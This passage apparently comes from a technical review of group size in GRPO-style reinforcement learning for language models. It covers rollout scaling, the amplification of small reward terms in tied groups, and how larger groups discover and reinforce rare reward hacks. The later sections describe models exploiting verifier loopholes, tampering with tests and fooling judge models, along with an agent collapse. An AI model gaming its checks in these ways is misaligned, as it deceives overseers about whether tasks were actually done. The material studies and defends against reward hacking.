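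Larger groups miss fewer tokens. A token with probability p is absent from all G draws with probability (1 − p)^G, so its expected contribution to U₊ or U₋ is p²(1 − p)^G. For p = 0.01, 85 per cent of p² is expected to remain in the third term with groups of 16, and 0.6 per cent with groups of 512. For p = 0.001, 98 per cent remains with groups of 16 and 60 per cent with groups of 512. Liu and colleagues conclude that with enough rollouts, each update raises the total probability of correct answers.

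The argument is weaker for methods that subtract the group average, as BroRL itself does. For such methods, the ordinary policy gradient changes the logit of token j by

$$\frac{\eta}{G}\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}A_i \;-\; p_j\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\Big),$$

where y_i is the token drawn in rollout i. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the second sum vanishes and the logits of unsampled tokens do not move. Sampled correct tokens go up and sampled wrong ones go down. In this model, a small step therefore cannot lower the total probability of correct tokens at any group size. Liu and colleagues do note that the third term is harmless when S is close to zero, but they still present it as the main source of instability in small groups.

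A correct token can still lose probability to another correct one, even in a larger group. In the example, the exact gradient of the pass rate, which corresponds to an infinite group, raises Y's probability and lowers X's, because Y's logit rises five times as fast as X's and the probabilities must sum to one.

### The simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. They ran 1,000 steps with groups of 4, 8, 16, 512 and 51,200, subtracting the group's average reward each time. With small groups, the probability of a correct token grew slowly and erratically, and some correct tokens ended up less likely than they started. With the largest groups, every correct token became more likely.

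The correct tokens started with equal logits, apart from a possible anchor token, so the simulation mostly leaves out the case in the example, where a common correct answer crowds out a rare one. All group sizes also ran for the same number of steps, so the larger groups had far more draws in total. If all tokens start out equally likely, 1,000 steps with groups of 4 would sample about 3 per cent of the correct tokens at least once, compared with 98 per cent for groups of 512. Running groups of 4 for 128 times as many steps would show how much of the difference comes from group size.

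### Restarting a stalled model

The language-model experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 3,000 steps with ProRL. One run continued with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The BroRL run used 128 prompts per step and 512 rollouts per prompt. The rollout counts in the table include tied groups, which the software later discarded.

| Run | Extra steps | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
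|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| G = 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| G = 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| G = 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| G = 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With roughly equal numbers of rollouts, the run with groups of 512 scored higher than the run with groups of 16, by 0.6 points in mathematics and code and by 1.3 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles. It also took less time, because the hardware generated 72 rollouts per second instead of 37, partly because rollouts on the same prompt can share stored computation. More of its rollouts were usable, 62 per cent compared with 41 per cent, because the rollouts in a large group are less likely to all receive the same reward.

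The gains are real but small. After about 140 hours of training, BroRL's advantage was 0.33 percentage points on more than 10,000 problems. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the significance test accounts for variation between problems, not between training runs. In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement over the starting model came from the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems. The evidence from code is stronger, because all four benchmarks improved. The smaller groups' decline on Reasoning Gym came mostly from one category, algorithmic puzzles, where the score fell from 58.2 to 55.6.

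Both runs divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so GRPO's tendency to reweight prompts as groups grow cannot explain the difference. Batch size might explain it, because the BroRL run used eight times as many rollouts per update and, to match, a learning rate 2.8 times as high. Liu and colleagues did not include a run with 4,096 prompts and 16 rollouts each, which would have matched the BroRL run's batch size. They also tried no group size between 16 and 512, so the experiment cannot show where the gains stop.

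### Rollouts with overlapping gradients

Rollouts on the same prompt may teach the model much the same thing, which would limit the gains from larger groups. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this by comparing the gradients of individual rollouts in groups of 2 to 256. It used the gradient of the model's output layer as a stand-in for the full gradient, which takes too much compute to calculate for every rollout.

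Their first measure, the *participation ratio*, estimates how many directions the gradients occupy. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of dot products between the gradients:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Gradients spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions have a ratio of 10, and gradients along a single line have a ratio of 1. The second measure, the *effective sample size*, weights each gradient by its advantage and is the squared length of the weighted gradients' sum divided by the sum of their squared lengths. Eight identical weighted gradients give 8, eight perpendicular ones give 1, and ones that cancel give less than 1.

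As groups grew, the participation ratio levelled off and, under ordinary GRPO, the effective sample size fell. Late in the training of a seven-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size was only 0.31. Chang and colleagues explain that the gradients in a group share a large component, which cancels out of the update because the advantages sum to zero, leaving only the differences between rollouts.

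Losing the common component does no harm, however, because it would make all the sampled answers more likely, right or wrong. A baseline is meant to remove it. The effective sample size still counts this component in the denominator, so a low value does not necessarily mean the update is poor.

Chang and colleagues also found that the share of squared gradient length in these differences rises with group size and then levels off. Independent rollouts would produce the same curve even if none were redundant. Their average log-probability gradient tends to zero as the group grows, so the share should be about 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts, which is 88 per cent for 8 rollouts and 98 per cent for 64.

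The participation ratio is better evidence that rollouts overlap, but overlapping rollouts can still be useful. With a pass-or-fail reward, the gradient of one prompt's pass rate is a single direction, and more rollouts can make the estimate of that direction more accurate without adding new directions.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8. The model learned faster with larger groups, even though the effective rank of the rollouts' gradient contributions, a count of directions similar to the participation ratio, was about 2 at every group size. Mishra et al. attribute the faster learning to a better estimate of the contrast between passing and failing answers.

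The constant rank of 2 is weak evidence about groups of hundreds, because it comes from only three group sizes, the largest of which was 8. The smallest group had two rollouts, so its rank could not have been higher. The theory also does not predict a rank of 2. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages add up to zero, but they only suggest that similar rollouts then concentrate the gradient in a few directions.

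The strongest evidence that overlap matters comes from SALT, a method by Chang and colleagues that tries to correct for it. SALT identifies the main directions in a batch's gradients and keeps the part of the advantages that follows them. From the rest it uses only the positive advantages, and it gives them more weight when cancellation is severe, so the update is biased by design.

With eight rollouts per prompt, SALT raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks to 53.6 per cent, from 51.2 per cent with GRPO. When Chang and colleagues replaced the main directions with random ones, accuracy was only 51.2 per cent, so the gain depended on the actual gradients, not just on the extra weight for positive advantages. They also varied the group size from 2 to 256 with a fixed rollout budget. GRPO and DAPO showed diminishing returns, while SALT's lead widened as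 groups grew. At least part of the plateau therefore depends on how the training rule combines the rollouts.

### Sweeps that level off

Some tasks reach a plateau with small groups. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that combine text and images. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 56.5 per cent with groups of 5, 57.5 with groups of 8, 57.4 with groups of 12 and 57.7 with groups of 16. Their standard schedule makes two passes through the data, so increasing the group size from 8 to 16 doubles the rollouts for an overall gain of 0.2 points. But accuracy on MMK12, a set of school science and mathematics problems, rose with every increase in group size, from 80.7 to 84.2 per cent, while other benchmarks moved up and down.

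A team at Meta found a plateau much further out. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether content breaks a platform's rules. They report these scores for two of their tasks:

| | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
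| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The score on Task 2 rose almost no further beyond 32 rollouts. The score on Task 1 barely improved from 8 to 16 rollouts, more than tripled by 64, then fell at 128. That drop may be noise, since the paper's error ranges for other Task 1 results are roughly ±0.1.

Batch size may also have contributed to the jump on Task 1. In a separate test, the same team increased the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024, and the share of violations that the model caught at 90 per cent precision rose from 0.18 to 0.81. At 2,048 it was 0.85, and doubling the batch again brought no further gain. If the group-size sweep kept the number of prompts fixed, larger groups also made the batches larger, which could account for much of the improvement.

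### What decides where the gains stop

The scorer limits group size mainly because scoring each rollout takes compute. In the content-moderation study, a second language model graded the reasoning in each rollout against several criteria, and Liu and colleagues say that its capacity restricted how many rollouts they could use. This limit does not explain why Task 2 stopped improving at 32 rollouts. A scorer that makes consistent mistakes would also cap accuracy, because extra rollouts average out only random errors. None of these studies varied scorer quality, so they provide no estimate of this effect.

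Gradient overlap explains why returns diminish, but it does not predict well where they end. Accuracy rose up to 8 rollouts in the multimodal study and up to 64 on the first moderation task, whereas groups of 2 would have been enough if an effective rank of 2 were the limit.

Task difficulty fits the results better, if it means difficulty for the model at its current stage of training. When the model solves a problem 25% of the time, groups of eight seldom tie and their baseline is already fairly accurate, so larger groups help little. When it solves a problem only 1% of the time, most groups of 64 still tie. BroRL started from a model that had trained for 3,000 steps and by then solved many prompts either nearly always or almost never. This may be why groups of 512 helped there, while 16 were enough for the multimodal model.

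Larger groups are not always better for harder problems, though, because most of the rollouts in very large groups can go to problems the model still fails, as in the compute-matched runs of Cheng and colleagues. Even with 512 rollouts per prompt, BroRL discarded 38 per cent of its rollouts because their groups tied. A group of 512 has at least an even chance of tying only when the pass rate is within about 0.0014 of 0 or 1. Neither BroRL nor ProRL improved consistently on a few benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may have been too few for the harder problems.

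## Minor reward terms in groups that tie on the main reward

Many training recipes add small terms to the main reward for correct format, short answers or progress on a long task, for example. When every rollout in a group fails the main check, their rewards differ only in these terms. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then makes the resulting advantages about as large as those from differences in the main reward.

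### The arithmetic of a small bonus

Suppose all eight rollouts on a prompt are wrong and one earns a format bonus of 0.01. The average reward is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033. The table compares this group with one where one rollout is correct and earns 1.

| One rollout in eight earns | Normalised advantage | Normalised, other seven | Mean-centred advantage | Mean-centred, other seven |
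|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0.01 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.00875 | −0.00125 |

The normalised advantages are identical because the size of the bonus scales both the numerator and the standard deviation, so it cancels. A well-formatted wrong answer in one group affects the weights as strongly as the only correct answer in another. Reducing the bonus does not help until it is close to the constant in GRPO's divisor. If that constant is 0.000001, the bonus would have to shrink to about 0.000003 to halve the advantage it produces.

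The bonus has little effect in a mixed group. With four correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a bonus of 0.01 moves a rollout's advantage by about 0.02. In the all-fail group, the same bonus moves the advantage by 3.0. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives the same effect for groups whose answers all agree. The weight an engineer gives a minor term therefore reflects its actual influence only in mixed groups. This may partly explain why, as *GDPO* reports, a model often keeps optimizing an easy reward after that reward's weight has been cut.

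### Which group sizes are exposed

Since a group fails throughout with probability (1 − p)^G, small groups and hard prompts are most exposed on this account.

The account works for a term such as length, which differs between almost any two answers. A yes-or-no bonus can tie as well. If a failed rollout earns the bonus with probability q, the share of groups that fail throughout and differ on the bonus is

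$$(1-p)^G\,\big[\,1-q^G-(1-q)^G\,\big].$$

| | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, common bonus (q = 0.5) | 71% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| p = 0.05, rare bonus (q = 0.05) | 15% | 22% | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| p = 0.01, common bonus (q = 0.5) | 84% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |
| p = 0.01, rare bonus (q = 0.05) | 18% | 31% | 48% | 58% | 51% |

When the bonus is rare, it affects moderately large groups the most, because small groups seldom contain a sample that earns it. Groups in which every answer is correct add to the effect if the minor term also varies among correct answers.

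### A prediction reward that made agents fail

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a minor reward term on agents that do simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Finishing a task earned 10 points. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The minor term was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Over a whole attempt it adds up to at most 0.1, or 1 per cent of the reward for success.

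With GRPO and groups of four, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed, at steps 30, 85 and 65 respectively. Their predictions became perfect and their success rates fell to zero. The collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time. Because it did almost nothing, its observations were easy to predict. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that avoids surprise does not stay in a dark room.

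Wang then removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives the four-billion-parameter model's success rate on 140 games after 150 steps.

| Prediction reward | Advantage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Normalised | 42.9% |
| Yes | Normalised | 0.7% |
| Yes | Normalised, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Yes | Mean-centred | 52.9% |
| No | Mean-centred | 57.9% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, and so did dropping the all-fail groups. Both results fit the arithmetic. Leave-one-out advantages and PPO also avoided the collapse, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales every group equally. Cutting the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not, and the largest advantages in all-fail groups stayed between 7 and 9 throughout. The prediction reward did not help, since the mean-centred run without it did at least as well.

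Amplification alone does not explain how far the model's success rate fell. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random noise of the same variance, success fell from 50 to 23 per cent in evaluations during training, but never settled at zero. Unlike the prediction score, the noise was not something the model could learn to raise. Switching off the division did not restore a model that had already collapsed, because every attempt failed and every prediction was perfect, which left almost nothing to learn from.

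None of the group sizes tested prevented the collapse. With 32 attempts per step in every run, the success rate first reached zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen. This may be because the collapse is self-reinforcing. As the model succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures, and when the success rate p is close to zero, the probability that a whole group fails, (1 − p)^G, is close to 1 at any of these sizes. In the run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from 50–60 per cent to 100 per cent.

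These runs are also a poor test of the arithmetic for small groups. The software treated each step of an attempt as a separate sample and normalised over all the steps in a group, so a group of four attempts could contain 200 samples. An outlier among 200 samples can have an advantage of about 14, compared with 1.5 among four. Groups of eight and sixteen had only one run each, which is too few to tell whether the order in which the runs collapsed was due to chance.

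### Testing for ties on the wrong score

DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces tied groups, so it should remove the groups that cause the problem, but only if the software checks for ties on the main reward. DAPO's published recipe checks whether the answers are all correct or all wrong. An open-source version in the training library verl lets users choose which score to check, including the combined reward. If they choose the combined reward, eight wrong answers of different lengths don't count as tied, so the filter keeps them.

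Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, measured how much this choice can lower accuracy. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus a length penalty, which rose to 0.3 at 512 characters. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K for 40 steps, with 32 prompts per step and groups of five samples. To isolate the filter's effect, Yu set the advantages of the filtered groups to zero and did not replace those groups. The table gives final accuracy for this model, which started at about 71.5 per cent, and for a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH, which started at about 52 per cent.

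| Model, data and advantage | No filter | Filter on combined score | Filter on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K, normalised | 8.0% | 4.0% | 75.4% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K, mean-centred | 71.8% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| 7B, MATH, normalised | 0% | 0% | 64.7% |
| 7B, MATH, mean-centred | 67.5% | 63.9% | 66.5% |

The first row averages four runs per filter, and the others are single runs. With normalised advantages, filtering on the combined score was no better than not filtering, and the models' answers shrank to a few tokens. Before training degraded, the combined-score filter removed about 2 of the 32 groups per step, while the correctness filter removed 16 to 24. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 gave the same pattern. With mean-centred advantages, the choice of filter made almost no difference.

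Yu repeated the comparison with verl's own DAPO software, which does delete and replace groups, and changed only the score used in the filter. Accuracy fell from 71.6 to 16.0 per cent when the filter used the combined score, and rose from 71.4 to 76.3 per cent when it used correctness. The software generated replacement groups in 29 of 40 steps when filtering on correctness and in none when filtering on the combined score. It gave no error or warning in either case.

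Yu blames the collapse on all-fail groups, in which the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage, but all-pass groups may also have contributed. The length penalty applies to correct answers too, and a model that is right 71.5 per cent of the time will produce many all-pass groups, in which normalisation amplifies the preference for short answers just as much. The correctness filter removes both kinds of group, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A good test would be to use the same penalty in a full training run of the seven-billion-parameter model that solved 91 per cent of GSM8K at the start. It had at most one all-fail group among 32, so nearly all of its tied groups would be all-pass.

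The effect of a minor term depends on what it rewards as well as how much it is amplified. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, or penalised wrong answers in the wrong format, none of the runs (one per setting) collapsed within 40 steps. Three tokens leave no room for reasoning, whereas a model can pad its answers or format them neatly and still solve the problem.

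Another remedy is to change the reward instead of the filter. *GDPO* describes giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. If only correct answers can get a format bonus, the bonus is zero throughout an all-fail group, so the group ties again and drops out of the update. The bonus can still be amplified in all-pass groups, but there the engineer often wants a preference between correct answers.

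### Small terms that help

The same effect is useful when the minor term rewards behaviour that improves accuracy. Gwak and Ritter trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on thirty competition problems without reference answers. Each answer earned +1 if it matched the most common answer in its group and −1 otherwise. Adding a term worth at most 0.05, which favoured a particular pattern of uncertainty in the reasoning, raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points.

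Amplification may also explain an earlier result from *GDPO*, in which a model trained to call software tools learned the required format only with the division. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 points and the format reward was at most 1, so format had little influence without the division.

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a minor term to get a signal from tied groups. They trained robot-control models in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing the task plus up to 0.2 for doing it cleanly, which by default meant not hitting other objects hard. They used leave-one-out advantages because dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel the 0.2. The method matched ordinary GRPO's best success rate with 22 to 56 per cent fewer rollouts on four tasks. When they put the division back, training was less stable and the savings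 were smaller.

Their sweep is the clearest support for the link with group size. With rollouts per update fixed at 512, the gain over the pass-or-fail reward was largest with groups of 8, smaller with 16 and almost zero with 32, as expected if the minor term matters mainly in groups that tie. However, applying the term to every group gave nearly twice the success rate of applying it only to tied groups, so it must also have helped in mixed groups.

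### Rewards that rarely tie

The evidence against relying on larger groups as a safeguard comes from machine translation. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained Sarashina, a three-billion-parameter model, to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of two continuous scores, BLEURT for translation quality and jReadability for ease of reading. Their method, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each score separately within the group before adding them.

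| | Quality, GRPO | Readability, GRPO | Quality, MO-GRPO | Readability, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| G = 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| G = 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| G = 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Under GRPO, larger groups raised readability and lowered quality. The tie arithmetic does not apply here, because two translations almost never get exactly the same quality score, which leaves almost no tied groups for a larger G to reduce. Ichihara and colleagues show that, in very large groups, uncorrelated rewards influence the advantage in proportion to their standard deviations. Readability varied more than quality throughout training, so it dominated the advantage in ordinary groups of any size.

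This explains why GRPO favours readability but not why it does so more with six samples than with two. One possible reason is that the better of two answers always gets +1, while in a group of six an answer with an extreme readability score can get up to +2.24. Another is that larger groups pushed the model further towards the same flawed target. With the same number of prompts and steps, the run with groups of six would have had three times as many rollouts.

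Leaving out the division is also a less reliable remedy for rewards like these. Within a group, the divisor scales both scores equally, so it cannot change the balance between them. For Sarashina, mean-centred advantages improved the balance, with a quality of 0.67 and a readability of 0.73, compared with 0.62 and 0.86 for GRPO in the main experiment. But when a Llama model was trained to translate into Chinese, it answered in another language 71 per cent of the time with mean-centred advantages, 69 per cent with normalised ones and 6 per cent with MO-GRPO. Normalising each reward separately also has a drawback, since it enlarges a term that barely varies. Wang tried a version of this on the household tasks, with the prediction term capped at 0.1. It avoided the collapse but reached only 28 and 32 per cent in two runs, against 43 and 41 per cent for the same seeds without the prediction reward.

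The amplification can also return when continuous rewards nearly tie. Wang repeated the agent test on WebShop, a simulated online shop that grades each purchase from 0 to 1. Success was 60.4 per cent without the prediction reward, 1.0 per cent with it, and 59.4 per cent when mean-centred advantages replaced normalised ones.

The translation sweep is too small to settle how group size affects such rewards. It covers one model and one language pair, stops at six samples per prompt and gives a single score for each setting. Quality falls only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64, but readability rises by more, and both trends are steady.

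## How larger groups find and reinforce rare reward hacks

A reward hack exploits an unintended fault in the verifier, and a model may almost never produce one before training. A rare hack can spread only if the model samples it at least once during training and an update then makes it more likely. With a fixed number of prompts per step, larger groups raise the chance of sampling the hack in each step. Under GRPO, they also give a hack on a hard prompt more weight relative to the rest of what the model is learning.

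### Discovery

Let h be the hack rate, the probability that a single rollout is a reward hack. A step with B prompts and G rollouts per prompt contains at least one hack with probability

$$1-(1-h)^{BG}.$$

With 16 prompts per step and a hack rate of 0.1 per cent per sample, the chance that at least one sample in a step contains the hack is 23 per cent for groups of 16, 40 per cent for groups of 32 and 64 per cent for groups of 64.

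The formula depends on B and G only through their product, so larger groups find hacks in fewer steps because they add rollouts to each step. The first hack takes 1,000 rollouts on average at any group size, which is about four steps of 256 rollouts or one step of 1,024.

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same hack rate. That is reasonable if the loophole is in the software that runs all the tests, but a faulty test for one problem affects only that problem. Suppose one prompt in a hundred has a loophole and the model exploits it in 10 per cent of its rollouts on that prompt. The average hack rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of finding a hack in one step changes.

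| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per step | Every prompt hackable | One prompt in 100 hackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 × 64 | 256 | 23% | 4% |
| 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 64% | 15% |
| 64 × 16 | 1,024 | 64% | 41% |

On a hackable prompt, 16 rollouts already have an 81 per cent chance of including a hack, so another 48 add little. Sampling more prompts improves the chance of finding a hack much more. If only a few prompts have loopholes, larger groups delay discovery whenever they reduce the number of prompts sampled.

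Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows how a hack's frequency before training affects how quickly a model learns it. In each of several runs, a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 7.81 per cent of stories before training appeared in half of them within 11 steps. Words that started at 1.56 and 0.31 per cent took 18 and 45 steps to reach that level. A word that started at 0.16 per cent was in 47.7 per cent of stories after 100 steps and still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks can still emerge, but slowly. The exact relationship is less certain because the three lowest starting rates match one, two and three hits in 640 samples, too few to rank those words reliably. The experiment did not vary group size.

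Low hack rates are hard to measure before training. EleutherAI, a research organisation, suggests comparing the hack rate with the number of rollouts in the planned run, since a hack that is unlikely to occur even once is no threat. But finding no hacks in 10,000 test rollouts only rules out rates above 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a training run of 60,000 rollouts would contain about 18 hacks.

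EleutherAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of hacks and, at the first checkpoint, found two hacks in about 10,000 attempts. Four types of hack did not appear until much later, but by the last checkpoint these four types made up 44 per cent of attempts on the problems that allowed them. Most early hacks looked accidental, with no sign in the model's reasoning that it meant to cheat. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, the results are weak evidence of how fast reinforcement learning would spread the same hacks.

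### Reinforcement

If a hack is the only rollout in its group to earn the reward, its normalised advantage is √(G − 1), as derived earlier for any lone pass. The chance that a group contains such a hack is about Gh when h is far below 1/G and nothing else passes. Since the update averages over the G rollouts in the group, the expected push towards the hack is proportional to

$$Gh \times \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = h\sqrt{G-1}.$$

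With mean-centred advantages, the same calculation gives h(G − 1)/G, which hardly changes with group size.

| | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hack's normalised advantage | 3.87 | 5.57 | 7.94 |
| Expected push per step, relative to G = 16 | 1 | 1.44 | 2.05 |
| Expected push per rollout, 16 prompts per step | 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Weight relative to a prompt solved half the time | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
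| Lone hack's mean-centred advantage | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Expected push per step, mean-centred | 1 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

With mean-centred advantages, larger groups reinforce rare hacks more often but by less each time, so the average reinforcement does not increase. A group of 64 contains, on average, four times as many hacks as a group of 16, but each hack has about a quarter of the weight in the average.

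Under GRPO, raising the group size from 16 to 64 doubles the expected push toward a rare hack in each step. If the number of prompts stays at 16, the step takes four times as many rollouts, so the push per rollout halves. If the engineer cuts the number of prompts to four, the step still takes 256 rollouts, so the push per rollout doubles. This choice does not affect how large the push is relative to the push from a prompt the model solves half the time. That ratio may matter more than the size of the push, because Adam cancels much of any change in the overall length of the gradient.

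Larger groups amplify a hack's normalised advantage only when few rollouts in the group pass. If half pass, that advantage is +1 at every group size.

Some researchers leave out the division for this reason. *Cord* (2026), a method for masked diffusion language models, omits it partly because a lone minority outcome would otherwise get a weight of order √G. However, leaving it out has not been shown to prevent hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO resisted hacking better than RLOO, which does not divide, in models with two and eight billion parameters. The paper attributes this to the division, which shrinks extreme rewards.

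That explanation is plausible when a hack earns far more than an honest answer, because a lone hack's leave-one-out advantage grows with the reward while its normalised advantage does not. Pass-or-fail rewards have no extreme values for the division to shrink. The division also cannot be the whole explanation, because DAPO uses it, yet at two billion parameters DAPO was about as easy to hack as RLOO.

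### Why the reward cannot separate hacks from honest passes

An honest solution and a hack in the same group have the same advantage, so adding rollouts gives a better estimate of how often the model passes, but not of how often it passes honestly.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for verifiers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. With such a verifier, two situations can produce the same training record, including prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish them, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. A person or a stricter test might still recognise a hack, because either would add information about which answers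 are correct.

Moya and colleagues also work out when hacks grow as a share of all accepted answers. Let s_C, s_H and s_F be the average log-probability gradients of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Under the exact gradient of the average pass rate, q grows if

$$(s_H-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_F)+q\,\|s_H-s_C\|^2>0.$$

The term with q comes from rewarding the hacks themselves, so it is small while hacks are rare. The other term measures whether learning from correct answers also favours hacks over correct answers. If it does, the share of hacks can start to grow before the model has produced many of them. The formula leaves out GRPO's division, which would change these terms by weighting prompts differently.

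### Hard prompts give hacks the largest advantage

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested discovery and reinforcement in real training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with 32 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and a second language model as judge. Some judges accept certain answers that contain no mathematics. For 14 types of such answer, they measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 rollouts in a step to get the expected number of rewarded hacks per step, which they call *exposure*.

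The original model produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so they first fine-tuned it on a mixture that included some. Hacking took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the type of hack with the highest exposure spread first, while the type that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. The step at which hacking took hold was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and by then the successful hack had earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

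If hacking takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded hacks, quadrupling the rollouts per step would cut the number of steps before hacking by a factor of four and leave the total number of rollouts unchanged. The calculation of the expected push suggests a smaller reduction in steps, closer to a factor of two under GRPO. Lyu and colleagues kept the group size and the number of prompts fixed, so their runs do not show which estimate is better.

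They did vary the difficulty of the prompts. In 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting model, hacking took hold in seven runs on hard prompts and in none on easy ones. Early in training, easily fooled judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers to hard prompts and 61 to 67 per cent of answers to easy ones. An accepted hack therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts, about 2.6 times its advantage on easy ones. The two sets of prompts also came from different mixtures of sources, which may have contributed to the difference in hacking.

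In the hidden-word experiments, the word spread faster when answers tied on the main reward, because the hidden bonus was then the main difference between them. In a writing task with several requirements, the word spread to half of the answers in 38 steps when the model had to meet every requirement to earn the main reward, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when the task was so easy that every answer earned full marks, and 58 steps when partial credit let the model improve gradually.

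In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues showed that an uncaught hack has the largest advantage when few other rollouts in its group pass. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of 16, rechecking about a third of the passes with a stricter verifier and giving every hack they caught a lower reward than a failed rollout. Hacking fell from about 24 per cent of rollouts to nearly zero in all three runs when they rechecked the groups with the fewest passes first, but ended at 36 to 52 per cent when they rechecked groups in random order.

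### SimHack

The most direct evidence on group size and hacking comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's *SimHack* (2026). They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. This produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 runs, a program could interfere with how it was tested. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing, whether legitimately or through the loophole.

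Deng and colleagues had the full tests and knew the loopholes, so they could label every rollout as correct, a hack or other. In the larger set of runs, they also counted a working solution as a hack if it tampered with the testing. They defined *hacking onset* as the first training step when at least half of the rollouts were hacks. If a run never reached this point, they used its last step.

The onset of reward hacking varied a lot with prompt order, learning rate and group size, and also between runs that differed only in random seed. A higher hack rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the distribution of onset steps without training the model.

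1. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. The starting values come from sampling the untrained model, up to 1,024 times per prompt.
2. At each simulated step, it takes the next prompts in the training schedule and draws G results for each one from these probabilities.
3. It computes each result's normalised advantage, as GRPO does.
4. It then updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the step. Learned coefficients determine how much a correct answer or a hack on one prompt affects the others.

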